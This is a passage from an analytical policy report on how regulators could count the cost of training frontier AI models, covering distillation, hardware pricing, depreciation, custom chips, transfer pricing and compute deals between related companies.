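V3 was cheap mainly because its training used little compute. A standard approximation for training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, counting only the parameters active for each token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the example run. Its pre-training cost $1.62 per 10^18 FLOP, more than the $1.40 for the example run at the same $2 an hour. At V3's rate, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $162 million.

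*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, gives a comparable figure of $2.75 million for a 32-billion-parameter model at $2 per H100-hour, which implies about 1.4 million chip-hours. Its developers object to reducing training to a single dollar figure, citing DeepSeek's as an example, and prefer to report how long the work took. In one post-training stage, they tried four values of the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. Each trial used 256 chips for 36 hours, so the four trials took 36,864 chip-hours, or about $74,000 at $2 an hour. That is more than seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training.

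If a developer keeps one of four such versions and discards the rest, the Forum's principles count only a quarter of those hours. If it merges several versions into one model, the hours spent on each should count. Two developers running identical experiments could therefore report different costs because one discarded versions that the other merged.

### Teacher models and synthetic data

In distillation, the developer uses computing to train the teacher, run it to produce output, and train a smaller "student" model on that output. Policies typically count only the student's training, according to Epoch AI. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 percent as much computing to train. At that ratio, a student of the example model would cost $3 million to train, below even the RAISE Act's original $5 million threshold for distilled models. DistilBERT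 was tiny by current standards, and the ratio may well be less favourable at the frontier.

Adding the teacher's $100 million training cost brings the student's total to $103 million, before the cost of generating the teacher's output. But a developer can use one teacher to train many students. With ten students, counting the full $100 million towards each would count the same spending ten times. Splitting it equally would put each student at $13 million, below the threshold, and the shares would change whenever the developer trained another student. Counting the full amount seems better if the purpose is to identify capable models, since the tenth student learns as much from the teacher as the first.

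Synthetic data raises the same problem on a larger scale. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) discusses a model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's open Llama model on about a million worked solutions from DeepSeek's reasoning system. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training cost under $1,000, the research behind the solutions cost millions of dollars, and Meta and DeepSeek's combined research and development cost close to $1 billion. The training estimate looks low, because at 5,000 tokens per solution, 70 billion parameters and the example run's chip speed, the training takes about 1,500 chip-hours, or $3,000 at $2 an hour. Even at $3,000, the widest definition gives a cost more than 300,000 times the narrowest.

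Appenzeller and Perault wrote the article for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups and would benefit from rules that exempt them. The article also argues for thresholds based on revenue. For both reasons, its estimate that as much as 90 percent of a model's true cost comes before the final run deserves some caution. It is close to Denain and Wu's figure for OpenAI, but a16z's estimate also covers software development and data selection.

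### Staff, human-made data and safety work

Counting salaries could push a developer over the threshold in a close case. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total development cost of four models, including employee equity. At those proportions, adding staff would raise the example run's total from $220 million for development computing alone to between $310 million and $430 million. The increase would be smaller if the computing were valued at cloud rental rates, because the percentages are based on the cost of owning the hardware, which was on average about half the cost of renting it.

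Two honest accountants could easily disagree about the staff figure. The paper's estimates are based on lists of contributors, with 284 names for GPT-4 and 941 for Google's Gemini Ultra, and on assumptions about how much of each person's time went into the model, which for most models ranged from 5 to 80 percent. Excluding employee shares lowers the staff portion to roughly a fifth to a third of the total. If shares are counted, a rise in the company's valuation could push a model over the threshold without any change in the work.

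Purchased human-made data comes with invoices, so its cost is easier to count than staff time. Cottier and colleagues think the cost of acquiring data could be significant but leave it out, so there is no comparable percentage to apply to the example run. A rule that counted purchased data but not salaries would treat two similar developers differently if one hired a contractor to write examples and the other used its own employees.

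Counting safety spending towards the total would discourage safety work near the threshold. A developer with a $97 million training run could spend $5 million on safety tests and become subject to the rule, or skip the tests and stay outside it. Exempting all safety spending would be hard to police because post-training often makes a model safer and more useful at once. DeepSeek says its post-training both aligned V3 with human preferences and unlocked more of its potential. An exemption limited to tests that leave the model's parameters unchanged would be easier to police. It would cover attempts to make the model misbehave, for instance, but not further training in response to the results.

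### When several companies build one model

Appenzeller and Perault illustrate the allocation problem with a case in which developer A spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that developer B spent $40 million pre-training. A's development spending could be counted as its own $10 million or as the $50 million spent on the model in total. The choice doesn't matter under a $100 million trigger, since both figures fall below it. It would matter if B had spent $95 million, because the total would then be $105 million.

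If the rule counts only each company's own spending, A and B both stay below the line, although the finished model cost $105 million. Three companies could also take turns training one model at $40 million each and produce a $120 million model that the rule would not cover. If the rule counts everything that went into the model, A becomes responsible for a $105 million model after paying less than a tenth of the cost. The rule would also cover every other company that spends more than $5 million fine-tuning B's open model. This part of a16z's complaint is fair, because a free model that lowers the cost of entry for start-ups would also bring them under rules meant for large companies.

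SB 1047 addressed this with separate thresholds for fine-tuning, but these applied only when the original model was already covered. A $95 million base model was not covered, so the bill would not have covered A's model either. A law could instead use cumulative cost to decide whether a model is covered, and a separate minimum to decide which contributors have duties. With a $20 million minimum, B would be responsible for the $105 million model and A would not. This is also awkward, because B would acquire duties through something A did after B had published the model.

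When a system combines models, regulators also need a rule for where one model ends and another begins. Many image generators pair a denoising model, which turns random noise into a picture, with CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to text. The Frontier Model Forum would add the computing together if the developer trains the parts jointly, and keep it separate if the parts only work side by side. This makes the Forum's count quite broad, since joint training brings in all the computing used on the components earlier. A regulator adding up one company's models would also need to count a shared base model only once, as Denain and Wu did in their estimates.

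Appenzeller and Perault ask how A is supposed to obtain reliable cost data from other developers. This is harder when B is in another country and only that country's government can inspect its records. Chip-hours would be more useful to A's government than a dollar total, because the government could multiply them by whatever price the treaty specified. DeepSeek published its chip-hours with V3, and a treaty could require the same of anyone who releases an open model above a certain size. For a closed model used under licence, the treaty would have to require the licensor to provide the figures.

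## Pricing rented and self-owned hardware

A developer that rents its chips is billed per chip-hour, but one that owns them has no such bill, so anyone who wants a dollar figure has to choose how to price the hours. At the prices set out below, buying the whole cluster for the example run costs $708 million. The amortised cost (the share of that price that belongs to the months of the run) plus electricity is $64 million, and renting the same hours from a cloud company would cost $140 million. A $100 million trigger therefore applies if the run is priced by purchase or rent, but not if it is priced by amortised cost plus electricity.

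### One run at three prices

Epoch AI collected public price listings for H100 servers, which generally came to about $35,000 per chip. The largest cloud companies pay much less. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that Epoch cites, put their 2025 price at $190,000 for an eight-chip server, or $23,750 per chip. A cluster also needs cables and switches to connect its servers, which Cottier and colleagues take to be 19 percent of the hardware bill. Dividing the per-chip prices by 0.81 to include this equipment gives about $43,200 at the listed price and $29,300 for a large buyer.

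The example run takes about six months on 16,384 chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3. A cluster of that size costs $708 million at the listed price and $480 million at the large buyer's price. Doubling the number of chips cuts the run to three months and doubles the purchase price, but the chip-hours stay the same. The purchase price therefore depends on the size of the cluster and is only loosely related to the model. If a company used the same cluster for one afternoon to train a tiny model, this measure would still count the full $708 million. The purchase price works rather well as a measure of who can enter the business, because a developer with less than $100 million could buy fewer than about 2,300 chips at the listed price and would need more than about three and a half years for the run.

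Amortised cost depends on how long the run uses the chips. If the owner spreads $43,200 evenly over six years of 8,760 hours each, a chip-hour costs 82 cents and the example run costs $58 million. Electricity adds about 9 cents per chip-hour, or $6 million for the run, if an eight-chip server draws 10 kilowatts at full load and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the American average in Epoch AI's data-centre model. This calculation uses Cottier and colleagues' estimates that GPUs average 75 percent of their maximum power and that the largest companies' data centres use another 10 percent for cooling and power distribution.

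The run costs $140 million at $2 an hour, the rental rate that DeepSeek and the developers of Olmo 3 assumed. It costs $281 million at $4 an hour, which is well inside the range that CodeSOTA listed in April 2026.

### The estimates for 41 frontier models

Cottier and colleagues (2024) made the most careful comparison of these methods. They started with 276 notable models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and kept the 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive at release. They matched these models to 142 historical hardware prices, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental.

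Their amortisation formula doesn't use an accounting life. It assumes that a chip loses value as better chips come out, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves it with about 72 percent of its value after one year and 52 percent after two. The cost of a run is the value that the chips lose while it lasts:

**amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10**

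The last two factors multiply to 0.32, so a chip loses value at a rate of 32 percent a year, about as fast as it would under a three-year accounting life. For the example run on newly released chips at $43,200 each, the formula gives $112 million before electricity. The result falls to $81 million if the run starts a year after the chips' release, and to $59 million after two years. A developer could get below the trigger by waiting.

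The formula approximates an exponential decline with a straight line, so it is most accurate for short runs. Over six months on 16,384 new chips, the exact calculation gives $103 million, so the formula overstates the cost by about $8 million. The assumed rate of decline may also be too fast for H100s. Epoch AI's average price for new chips of that generation fell from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025, a drop of 17 percent, while the formula implies 48 percent. The upgraded and more expensive H200s raise the 2025 average, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

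GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the paper by this method, at $40 million for the final run, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost $800 million. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice the amortised ones on average, but costs grew at almost the same rate under both methods, 2.4 times a year for amortised cost and 2.5 times for rental. The choice of method therefore has little effect on the trend, but it can change whether a particular model is found to have passed $100 million.

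On average, chips made up 44 percent of the amortised cost plus energy. The rest of the server made up 29 percent, the network between servers 17 percent, and energy 9 percent. For the four models whose full development cost the paper estimated, including staff, hardware made up 47 to 64 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. An error in the chip price therefore changes the cost estimate far more than an error of the same percentage in the electricity price.

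For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues' 90 percent range runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, which puts GPT-4 anywhere between $12 million and $160 million. They recommend amortised cost for frontier models because large developers usually pay less than cloud prices. That seems sensible, but they could test it against only two models whose developers had published enough information, and both developers seem to have paid more than the amortised estimate. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, against estimates of $0.7 million amortised and $1.5 million at cloud prices. For BLOOM, the size of the research grant implies about $1.2 million, against estimates of $0.8 million to $0.9 million amortised and $2 million at cloud prices.

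These numbers cover models released before 2024. Epoch AI has kept estimating amortised costs since then, and Poleg, who charts its figures, puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, or about $400 million in 2023 dollars. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have brought that closer to $740 million. Either growth has slowed or the most expensive runs are missing from Epoch's database, which has cost estimates for only some models.

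### How long a server lasts

Companies that publish accounts have to state a machine's useful life, the number of years over which they spread its price. In the first half of the 2020s, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all lengthened this period from three or four years to six, according to the technology analysts theCUBE Research. Amazon moved from five years to six in 2024, according to the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet, but went back to five from January 2025 for a subset of its servers and networking equipment. In a filing reproduced in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, Amazon attributed the reversal to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI.

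In the same month, Meta instead lengthened the useful life of most of its servers to 5.5 years. This cut its 2025 depreciation expense by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, according to Hudson Labs. CTech reports that Meta has since assigned a useful life of seven years to some servers that do no AI work. Amazon and Meta drew opposite conclusions from the same news about AI hardware, both apparently within accounting rules.

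Outside estimates vary at least as much. Fortune (2026) reports one critic's view that AI hardware becomes obsolete well before five or six years, because its revenue soon stops covering depreciation, operation and the cost of capital. In *TPUv7*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) put the economic life of a GPU cluster at four to five years. TheCUBE Research expects five years, reasoning that chips too old for frontier training can still run finished models for customers.

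The table re-costs the example run for each life, electricity included.

| Useful life | Who uses or proposes it | $29,300 per chip (large buyer) | $43,200 per chip (listed price) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | Alphabet, Microsoft | $45 million | $64 million |
| 5.5 years | Meta, most servers | $49 million | $69 million |
| 5 years | Amazon, some servers | $53 million | $75 million |
| 4 years | Low end of Patel and colleagues' range | $65 million | $93 million |
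| 3 years | Low end of the cloud companies' earlier practice | $84 million | $121 million |

With the hardware lifetimes that the four companies now report, the run costs less than $100 million in every case. A developer that paid the listed price would exceed that amount if it assumed a lifetime shorter than about 3.7 years. For a whole data centre with one gigawatt of servers, Epoch AI estimates a yearly cost of about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Lifetime has such a large effect because Epoch AI puts the up-front cost at $38 billion and the running cost at only $0.9 billion a year.

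Writing chips off over a shorter period can make a cost trigger less strict. Suppose two developers bought H100s at the start of 2023 and each began the example run in late 2026. The one that wrote its chips off over three years would report only the $6 million it spent on electricity, while the one that chose six years would report $64 million for the same work. A treaty could make the figures comparable by requiring everyone to use the same period and to keep counting a charge for chips after their owners have written them off, but the signatories would still have to negotiate the number of years.

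### Buildings, capital and idle hours

Amortised cost also depends on which of the owner's other expenses are included. Cottier and colleagues leave out the building, the data centre's staff and maintenance, and interest on loans to buy the hardware. Including these could raise the cost of the example run above the threshold, even at the same chip price.

Epoch AI estimates that a frontier data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, construction, and electrical and cooling equipment. At 1.25 kilowatts per H100, the $14 billion comes to $17,500 per chip. This cost is spread over more years than the cost of the servers because the building outlasts them. In Epoch's data-centre model, each dollar spent on facilities adds 13 cents a year to costs, including a return on capital, which comes to $18 million for the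 example run.

Epoch counts 24 cents a year for each dollar spent on servers and networks. An accountant who spreads the price over six years and ignores the cost of capital would count just under 17 cents. An economist would want to include the cost of capital, since the $708 million invested in chips could have earned a return elsewhere, but a company's depreciation expense leaves it out.

Idle time raises the cost of every hour the chips work. Epoch assumes that a data centre runs at 71 percent of capacity when it estimates electricity use. If owners kept their chips busy for the same share of hours and spread the cost over only those hours, each busy hour would cost 41 percent more than if the chips were never idle. The next table adds the items one at a time, starting from a six-year life.

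| Running total for the example run | Servers at $23,750 per chip | Servers at $35,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Servers only | $32 million | $47 million |
| Plus the network between servers | $39 million | $58 million |
| Plus electricity | $45 million | $64 million |
| Plus the building | $63 million | $82 million |
| With Epoch AI's capital charge on servers and network | $81 million | $107 million |
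| With idle hours spread over working hours | $111 million | $149 million |

The last figure in the right-hand column is close to the $140 million that the run costs at a rental price of $2. A cloud company has to recover the cost of its buildings, capital and idle hours from customers, which probably explains much of the twofold gap that Cottier and colleagues found. Most of the difference between owning and renting is a real cost that the amortised method leaves out.

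### Chips that developers design themselves

All of these calculations start from a purchase price, but some developers train on chips that were never sold on the open market. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Broadcom, a chip company, handles the physical design and arranges production, then sells the finished chips to Google at a price neither company publishes.

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of a fourth-generation TPU in two ways. They scaled down the estimated cost of an H100 to get a manufacturing cost of about $2,200, and they estimated that a GPU of equal performance would have sold for about $12,100. The first figure leaves out development costs and the second includes a seller's profit, so they took the geometric mean, $5,200. Epoch AI later estimated $3,400, based on component costs and Broadcom's statements about its profit margin. Using that figure would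 cut the estimated hardware cost of any model trained on those chips by about a third. The paper's error range is wider for TPU-trained models than for others, at 0.2 to 5 times the central estimate, so Gemini Ultra's estimated cost of $30 million could be anywhere from $6 million to $150 million.

The seventh generation, Ironwood, has several prices. Epoch AI estimates that each chip costs about $5,000 to make and that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for it, although one research firm that Epoch cites put a similar price at $8,000. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic is buying 400,000 Ironwood chips in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each. The rack price includes equipment that the $12,000 does not, but much of the remaining difference is profit.

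Profit is also what separates the hourly figures. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* defines internal cost as what a chip costs the company that designs and operates it, and external cost as what a customer pays to buy or rent it, including the vendor's margin. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, put Google's internal cost for Ironwood at $1.03 per chip-hour. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic rents the same chip from Google for $1.60. Ironwood's peak speed is about 2,300 trillion operations a second, so at 40 percent utilisation the example run takes 30 million chip-hours. It costs Google $31 million and Anthropic $48 million. (Google also owns part of Anthropic, which makes the rent a transfer-pricing question as well.)

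The internal figures are also unstable. Patel and colleagues' percentages imply that Google's internal cost was about $1.28 in November 2025, a quarter higher than the figure Ibarra and colleagues gave ten months later. An inspector without access to Google's contracts could not tell whether the cost had fallen or the analysts had revised their assumptions.

Amazon is in an even better position because it bought the company that designs its chips. According to estimates collected by Epoch AI, its Trainium2 chip costs it around $4,000 and is about two-thirds as fast as an H100. An H100 sells for more than $20,000. NVIDIA, which also trains models, is the extreme case. Cottier and colleagues put the manufacturing cost of an H100 cluster at $8,665 per chip. At that cost and with a six-year life, NVIDIA could do the example run for about $18 million, including electricity, while the same run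 on the same machines would cost a customer $64 million.

### What a notional price solves

SB 1047 would have required developers to apply a notional price whether they owned or rented their hardware. Such a price would have a large advantage in a treaty, because nobody would have to agree on the hardware's useful life or examine a supplier's contract.

There is also a decent economic argument for pricing self-owned chips at rental rates. An owner that trains a model on its own chips gives up the rent it could have charged, so the rental price measures the value of what it used. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would let developers without exact information make reasonable estimates from the market value of compute, provided they document the method, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset. Its definition of development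 excludes buying hardware, which rules out using the cluster's purchase price.

An owner may object that a run that cost it $64 million counts as $140 million at rental prices. This is harmless if legislators know about the difference when they set the threshold. On Cottier and colleagues' average, a threshold of $100 million at rental prices is equivalent to about $50 million of amortised cost.

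The harder problem is that SB 1047 did not specify whether long contracts count towards the average. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes and found that large customers could pay substantially less than the public price. They therefore used the three-year commitment rate by default, even for developers that might have committed for a shorter period. A regulator who reads "average market price" as the on-demand price will get a much higher figure. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, lists Google's public prices for the sixth-generation TPU as $2.70 an hour on demand, $1.89 with a one-year commitment and $1.22 with a three-year commitment. That chip is slightly slower than an H100, so the example run would take about 76 million chip-hours. It would cost $204 million on demand, $143 million at the one-year rate and $92 million at the three-year rate.

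New York's 2025 wording, which required *published* prices, would not have settled which price to use, because Google publishes all three. A workable rule would have to specify both the chip and the length of the commitment.

Some chips have no published price. Spheron found none for Ironwood, which leaves only the estimate of what Anthropic pays, and a chip that its designer keeps for its own use has no rental price. Cottier and colleagues filled such gaps with the price of similar hardware or the price at a nearby date. A regulator could do likewise and scale an H100's rent by speed. Ironwood is about 2.3 times as fast, so a $2 rent for the H100 becomes $4.65 for Ironwood, and the example run costs $140 million on either chip. The costs match because this method sets price in proportion to speed. At equal utilisation, every run of 10^26 operations would then cost the same on every chip,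 so the dollar trigger would become a compute trigger.

Scaling from a newer chip instead of the H100 halves the estimate. Patel and colleagues' figures imply that a GB200, from the next NVIDIA generation, costs about $2.29 an hour to own and run. The GB200 is roughly as fast as Ironwood, so at that rate the example run costs somewhat under $70 million. The state whose company designed the unlisted chip would have good reason to argue for the GB200 comparison.

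## Transfer prices and compute deals between related companies

Some developers get their compute from a company in the same group, which lets the group choose the price. Suppose a group's cloud company owns the 16,384 H100s for the example run and its laboratory company trains the model. The price the cloud company charges the laboratory is a transfer price. At $2 a chip-hour the bill is $140 million, but at $1.35 it is $95 million, below a $100 million trigger. The group's pre-tax profit is the same either way, because the cloud company loses what the laboratory saves, and the group's consolidated accounts cancel out internal sales.

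Tax is the main limit on the prices that companies in the same group can charge each other. The lower bill moves $45 million of profit from the cloud company to the laboratory. If the laboratory's country taxes profits at a rate ten percentage points higher, the group pays an extra $4.5 million in tax, which could well be worth it to stay outside a strict regime. If the laboratory's country has the lower rate, the group both saves tax and avoids the trigger.

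### The arm's-length principle and its methods

Under the arm's-length principle, a tax office calculates the profits of related companies as if they had traded at the price unrelated companies would have agreed in the same circumstances. The standard manual is the Transfer Pricing Guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The OECD (2022) calls the principle the international consensus on valuing cross-border transactions between associated enterprises. China is not a member, but its tax law also has an arm's-length rule.

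The OECD lists five methods for setting transfer prices. The resale price method works back from what the buyer charges its own customers, so it is little help when a laboratory uses the chip-hours itself. The profit split method divides the two companies' joint profit, but a model that has just finished training has not yet produced any. That leaves the comparable uncontrolled price, cost plus and transactional net margin methods.

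The comparable uncontrolled price method takes the price from a similar deal between unrelated companies. At public H100 rates, the example run costs anywhere from $116 million to $483 million, so an inspector has to adjust for differences between the deals, such as whether the customer fills a whole cluster for six months or rents eight chips for an afternoon. The length of the contract also matters. At Google's three-year TPU rate, the run costs $92 million.

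The cost-plus method starts with the supplier's costs and adds the mark-up that independent suppliers earn on similar work. With an illustrative mark-up of 10 percent and chips at the listed price with a six-year life, the example run costs $70 million if the supplier's costs include only servers, network and electricity. It costs $124 million if they also include the building and the hours when the chips are idle.

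Under the transactional net margin method, the inspector checks the supplier's operating profit instead of its price. The inspector finds independent companies in the same business, works out their profit relative to costs, sales or assets, and sets the bill so that the supplier earns a similar return. Suppose comparable companies earn between 5 and 15 percent a year on their equipment. The cluster cost $708 million and the run occupies it for just under half a year, so the supplier's profit on the run should be between $17 million and $52 million. Adding the $82 million for servers, network, electricity and building brings the cost of the run to between $99 million and $134 million.

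This method normally tests a company's profit for a whole year. A cloud company could undercharge for one training run by $40 million, overcharge for other work by the same amount and still report a normal profit. Companies have room to do this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic, for example, keeps all its computing in one pool and hasn't explained how it divides that pool between training and other work.

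In a cost contribution arrangement, related companies pool the cost of developing something instead of selling compute to each other, and each pays in proportion to the benefit it expects. If one affiliate expects 60 percent of the income from a model and another expects 40 percent, they contribute $84 million and $56 million to a $140 million training run. A trigger above $84 million that counts each company's spending separately would miss both. The companies must also value whatever each member contributes, so if one contributes chip-hours, they still have to decide what those are worth.

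| Method | Assumption | Cost of the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable uncontrolled price | Lowest public H100 price, $1.65 an hour | $116 million |
| Comparable uncontrolled price | Highest public H100 price, $6.88 an hour | $483 million |
| Comparable uncontrolled price | Three-year price for Google's sixth-generation TPU | $92 million |
| Cost plus 10 percent | Servers, network and electricity | $70 million |
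| Cost plus 10 percent | Building and idle hours as well | $124 million |
| Transactional net margin | 5 percent return on equipment | $99 million |
| Transactional net margin | 15 percent return on equipment | $134 million |
| Cost contribution arrangement | $2 an hour, benefits shared 60 to 40 | $84 million and $56 million |

A tax office can tolerate a spread like this much better than a regulator can. The Guidelines accept that comparables often produce a range of prices, and a tax office makes no adjustment if the group's price falls inside the range. An error of $5 million in the price changes the tax bill by perhaps $1 million. Under a cost trigger, the same $5 million can determine whether the regulation applies, and a group could choose the lowest price in the range without breaking any tax rule.

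### What tax disputes look like

Comparable deals between unrelated companies are often scarce. *Statement of the arm's length principle* (2022), a chapter of the Guidelines, acknowledges that the principle is hard to apply to groups that integrate the production of highly specialised goods, deal in unique intangibles or provide specialised services. A group that designs its own chips and trains its own models on them fits all three descriptions.

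A company and a tax authority can value the same technology very differently. In 2005, Amazon's American parent gave a Luxembourg subsidiary the right to use its technology in Europe under a cost-sharing arrangement, which required the subsidiary to pay for the technology that already existed. Amazon valued it at $254.5 million, while the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) valued it at about $3.5 billion, nearly 14 times as much. The US Tax Court largely sided with Amazon in 2017, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2019.

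The American ruling had no legal force in Europe, where the European Commission had ordered Luxembourg to recover about €250 million in tax from Amazon. The Commission thought that a second Luxembourg subsidiary was paying too much to use the same technology. The EU's highest court ended that case in Amazon's favour in December 2023.

Microsoft disclosed in October 2023 that the IRS wanted another $28.9 billion in tax for 2004 to 2013, plus penalties and interest, mainly over transfer prices. Microsoft contested the claim.

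When two countries tax the same profit, most tax treaties let the two tax authorities negotiate a solution. OECD statistics for recent years show that transfer-pricing negotiations take around two and a half years on average, and each result covers only those two authorities, one taxpayer and certain years. At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler cite, the compute used in the largest training runs would rise about 32-fold in that time. Countries under an AI treaty would need to agree on what a training run cost before the run ends, or at least before the model is on sale.

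### What company filings reveal

Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, earns its revenue from other companies in the Alphabet group. Its British company's turnover rose from £266 million in 2019 to £826 million in 2020, and a loss of £477 million became a profit of £44 million. Costs rose much less, from about £717 million to £780 million, so the improvement came largely from what the group decided to pay for DeepMind's research. British accounting rules let a wholly owned subsidiary leave out the details of its dealings with its parent and other wholly owned members of the group, so an inspector could not expect to find a price for compute in the company's accounts.

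DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought many AI chips before setting up the laboratory. The DeepSeek-V3 report doesn't say what DeepSeek paid High-Flyer for computing, if it paid anything.

American companies must disclose more when they offer shares to the public. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers its February 2026 takeover of xAI, Elon Musk's AI laboratory. Because Musk already controlled both companies, SpaceX also combined their accounts for earlier years. This gives investors a better picture of the business, but it removes any charges between the two companies from the published totals.

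The filing lists deals with people and companies close to SpaceX. It describes SpaceX's agreements with Tesla, the car company that Musk runs, as "no less favorable to SpaceX than those generally available to unaffiliated third parties". This assures investors that SpaceX isn't overpaying, but a regulator with a cost trigger worries about underpayment, and a heavily subsidised price would satisfy the wording. The filing gives no such assurance for xAI's agreements with Tesla, under which xAI obtained goods and services worth $506 million in 2025.

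xAI's subsidiaries also lease computing equipment from Valor, an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board and holds 7.3 percent of its Class A shares. The three leases require payments of about $20.2 billion in total. SpaceX has to disclose them because American securities rules cover deals with directors and with anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a company's shares. Tax rules usually look for control or something close to it, and might well treat Valor as a stranger. In any case, the disclosure gives total payments without a number of chips, so nobody can derive a price per chip-hour from it.

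The price SpaceX charges an outside customer could serve as a comparable for pricing xAI's compute. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That is about $1.7 million an hour, enough to rent 856,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour or 428,000 at $4. An inspector would need to know which chips Anthropic gets, and how many, before using the contract to price other compute.

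### Suppliers that own shares in the developer

Minority shareholdings are harder to handle than corporate groups, because the supplier and developer are neither independent nor part of the same group. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after an agreement in October 2025, in which OpenAI also committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investors in Anthropic as well as its suppliers and rivals, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

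Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036 and must pay any shortfall. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon has in turn agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in $5 billion instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching milestones for computing capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Such terms make the cost of a single run harder to determine. If a developer uses only four-fifths of the capacity it pays for, each hour it uses costs 25 percent more than the contract rate, so a run that would cost $90 million at that rate costs about $113 million.

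A compute supplier that owns shares in its customer can also profit from those shares. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon booked a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. A $45 million discount on the example run is less than 0.3 percent of that gain. An investor in Amazon's position could therefore afford to undercharge for compute, though this doesn't show that Amazon undercharges Anthropic.

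The table shows four ways to pay for the example run. In each, the laboratory gets the same chip-hours, worth $140 million at $2 an hour.

| Deal | Cash paid for compute | What else changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rental | $140 million | Nothing |
| Discount in return for shares | $95 million | Laboratory gives the supplier $45 million in shares |
| High price with a rebate in shares | $180 million | Supplier gives the laboratory $40 million in its own shares |
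| Investment made in credits | Nothing | Laboratory gives shares for credits with a face value of $281 million at $4 an hour |

A trigger based on cash would miss the second and fourth deals and overstate the cost in the third. Real contracts include deals of each type. Semafor reported in 2023 that much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was cloud computing instead of cash. In October 2025, the chipmaker AMD agreed to let OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, in stages that depend partly on how many AMD chips OpenAI deploys. If those shares become valuable, OpenAI will have paid much less for its chips than the invoices show.

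*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes worth up to $42 billion that Broadcom accepts from Anthropic in place of quarterly rent on their lease. Anthropic can't draw the notes in cash, and interest of 9 percent a year (13 percent if Anthropic is in breach) is added to the debt each quarter. At 9 percent, $70 million of rent grows to about $109 million after five years. An accountant would normally call the $70 million the cost of the chips and the rest the cost of borrowing. But the same company sets both the rent and the interest rate, so it could lower the rent, raise the rate and still receive the same total.

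The published contracts leave out the price per block of chips. American rules allow this when a company treats the information as confidential and not material. An inspector in another country can therefore look up the interest rate but not the rent charged for the chips.

Shares and notes in a private company are also hard to value. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a small newsletter's comparison of company filings, finds that Amazon's and Anthropic's values for the same notes differ by $15.7 billion, even though both companies report to the same American regulator. It also counts 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and finds only four that both sides name in their filings. The method is a little crude, since a small contract may not be worth mentioning to a large company's shareholders, but it suggests that matching one side's records against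 the other's would often fail.

### Splitting the spending among companies

If a rule applies to each company's spending, a group can set up more companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider this objection to their own proposal, which would cover developers that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They reply that the law already has ways to look past corporate structure:

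- Veil piercing lets a court hold owners liable for their company's debts.
- Substantive consolidation lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of several companies.
- The integrated enterprise test in labour law treats companies with shared ownership and management as one employer.
- Common-control tests in banking law treat a company as controlling a bank if, for instance, it holds 25 percent of a class of voting shares.

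They add that few companies are at the frontier, so attempts at evasion would be particularly obvious.

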